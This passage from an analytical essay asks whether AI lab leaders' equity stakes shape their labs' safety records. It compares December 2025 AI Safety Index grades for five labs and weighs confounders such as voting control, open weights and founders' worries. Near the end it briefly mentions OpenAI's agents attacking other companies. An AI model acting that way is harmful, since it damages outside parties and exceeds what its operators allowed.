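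OpenAI offers less evidence of this kind. Its failure to deliver computing power was a choice against safety, and its proposal for limits has not yet required it to give anything up. Staying private did have a cost, but Altman bore little of it and had wanted to avoid running a listed company anyway. His decisions are better evidence of what he is willing to ask of his investors than of what he would sacrifice himself.

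### Comparing the labs

Another approach is to compare labs whose leaders own very different amounts of equity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. An A is worth 4.0 points and a D is worth 1.0.

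| Lab | Leader's stake | Grade, December 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $20 billion for each cofounder | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | None for Altman, almost $30 billion for Brockman | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public for Hassabis | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | About $907 billion in SpaceX for Musk | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | Roughly $200 billion for Zuckerberg | D | 1.10 |

Most of the figures for the stakes are from 2026, and the institute graded xAI before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. But the leaders' fortunes would have ranked in much the same order in December 2025, with Musk and Zuckerberg far ahead.

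The scores don't clearly show that owning shares makes leaders careless. The two leaders with the largest stakes run the two labs with the lowest scores, but the relationship disappears among the other three. Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI even though its chief executive has billions of dollars in shares and Altman has none. No company scored above a D on the institute's measure of plans for preventing an existential disaster, so the leaders' different stakes made little practical difference there.

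Five labs are also too few to rule out chance. If stakes had nothing to do with safety, Musk's and Zuckerberg's labs would still take the bottom two places one time in ten. Someone who compared the labs on ten unrelated traits, each with a one-in-ten chance of matching the grades this well, would have a 65% chance of finding at least one match by luck.

Musk and Zuckerberg differ from the other leaders in several ways besides the size of their stakes. Each has a majority of the votes in his company and runs a large social network. Meta released the weights of many of its models, which makes some safeguards impossible to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all had founders who worried about AI risk from the start and hired people who shared that worry. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust also put them under rules that Meta does not have. Any of these differences could explain the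 grades as well as the size of the leader's stake does, and more data of the same sort would not show which explanation is right.

Leaders' concern about AI could also affect the size of their stakes. Altman went without equity at OpenAI, which was founded as a charity because its founders worried about who would control AI. Hassabis accepted less money for DeepMind than he could have got elsewhere. If people who worry about AI tend to choose arrangements that leave them with fewer shares, small stakes would be correlated with higher grades even if shares had no effect on anybody's decisions.

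The index measures visible safety work better than hidden work. A lab that publishes a safety framework and answers the survey gets credit that a secretive lab may not get, even if it protects its models just as well. An organisation without the institute's interest in stricter AI regulation might have chosen different indicators, though that interest doesn't make the grades wrong.

Following one lab as its leaders' stakes change would be more useful, and Anthropic allows a rough version of this. The cofounders' fortunes grew more than fivefold between January 2026 and the November listing. Anthropic dropped its pause promise near the start of that period and delayed a model near the end, the opposite of the order one would expect if larger stakes made the founders less careful. But by November AI had become much more dangerous, Anthropic had far more cash, and its leaders had seen OpenAI's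 agents attack other companies. The founders' growing wealth may therefore have had no influence on either decision, or a harmful influence that these other changes outweighed.
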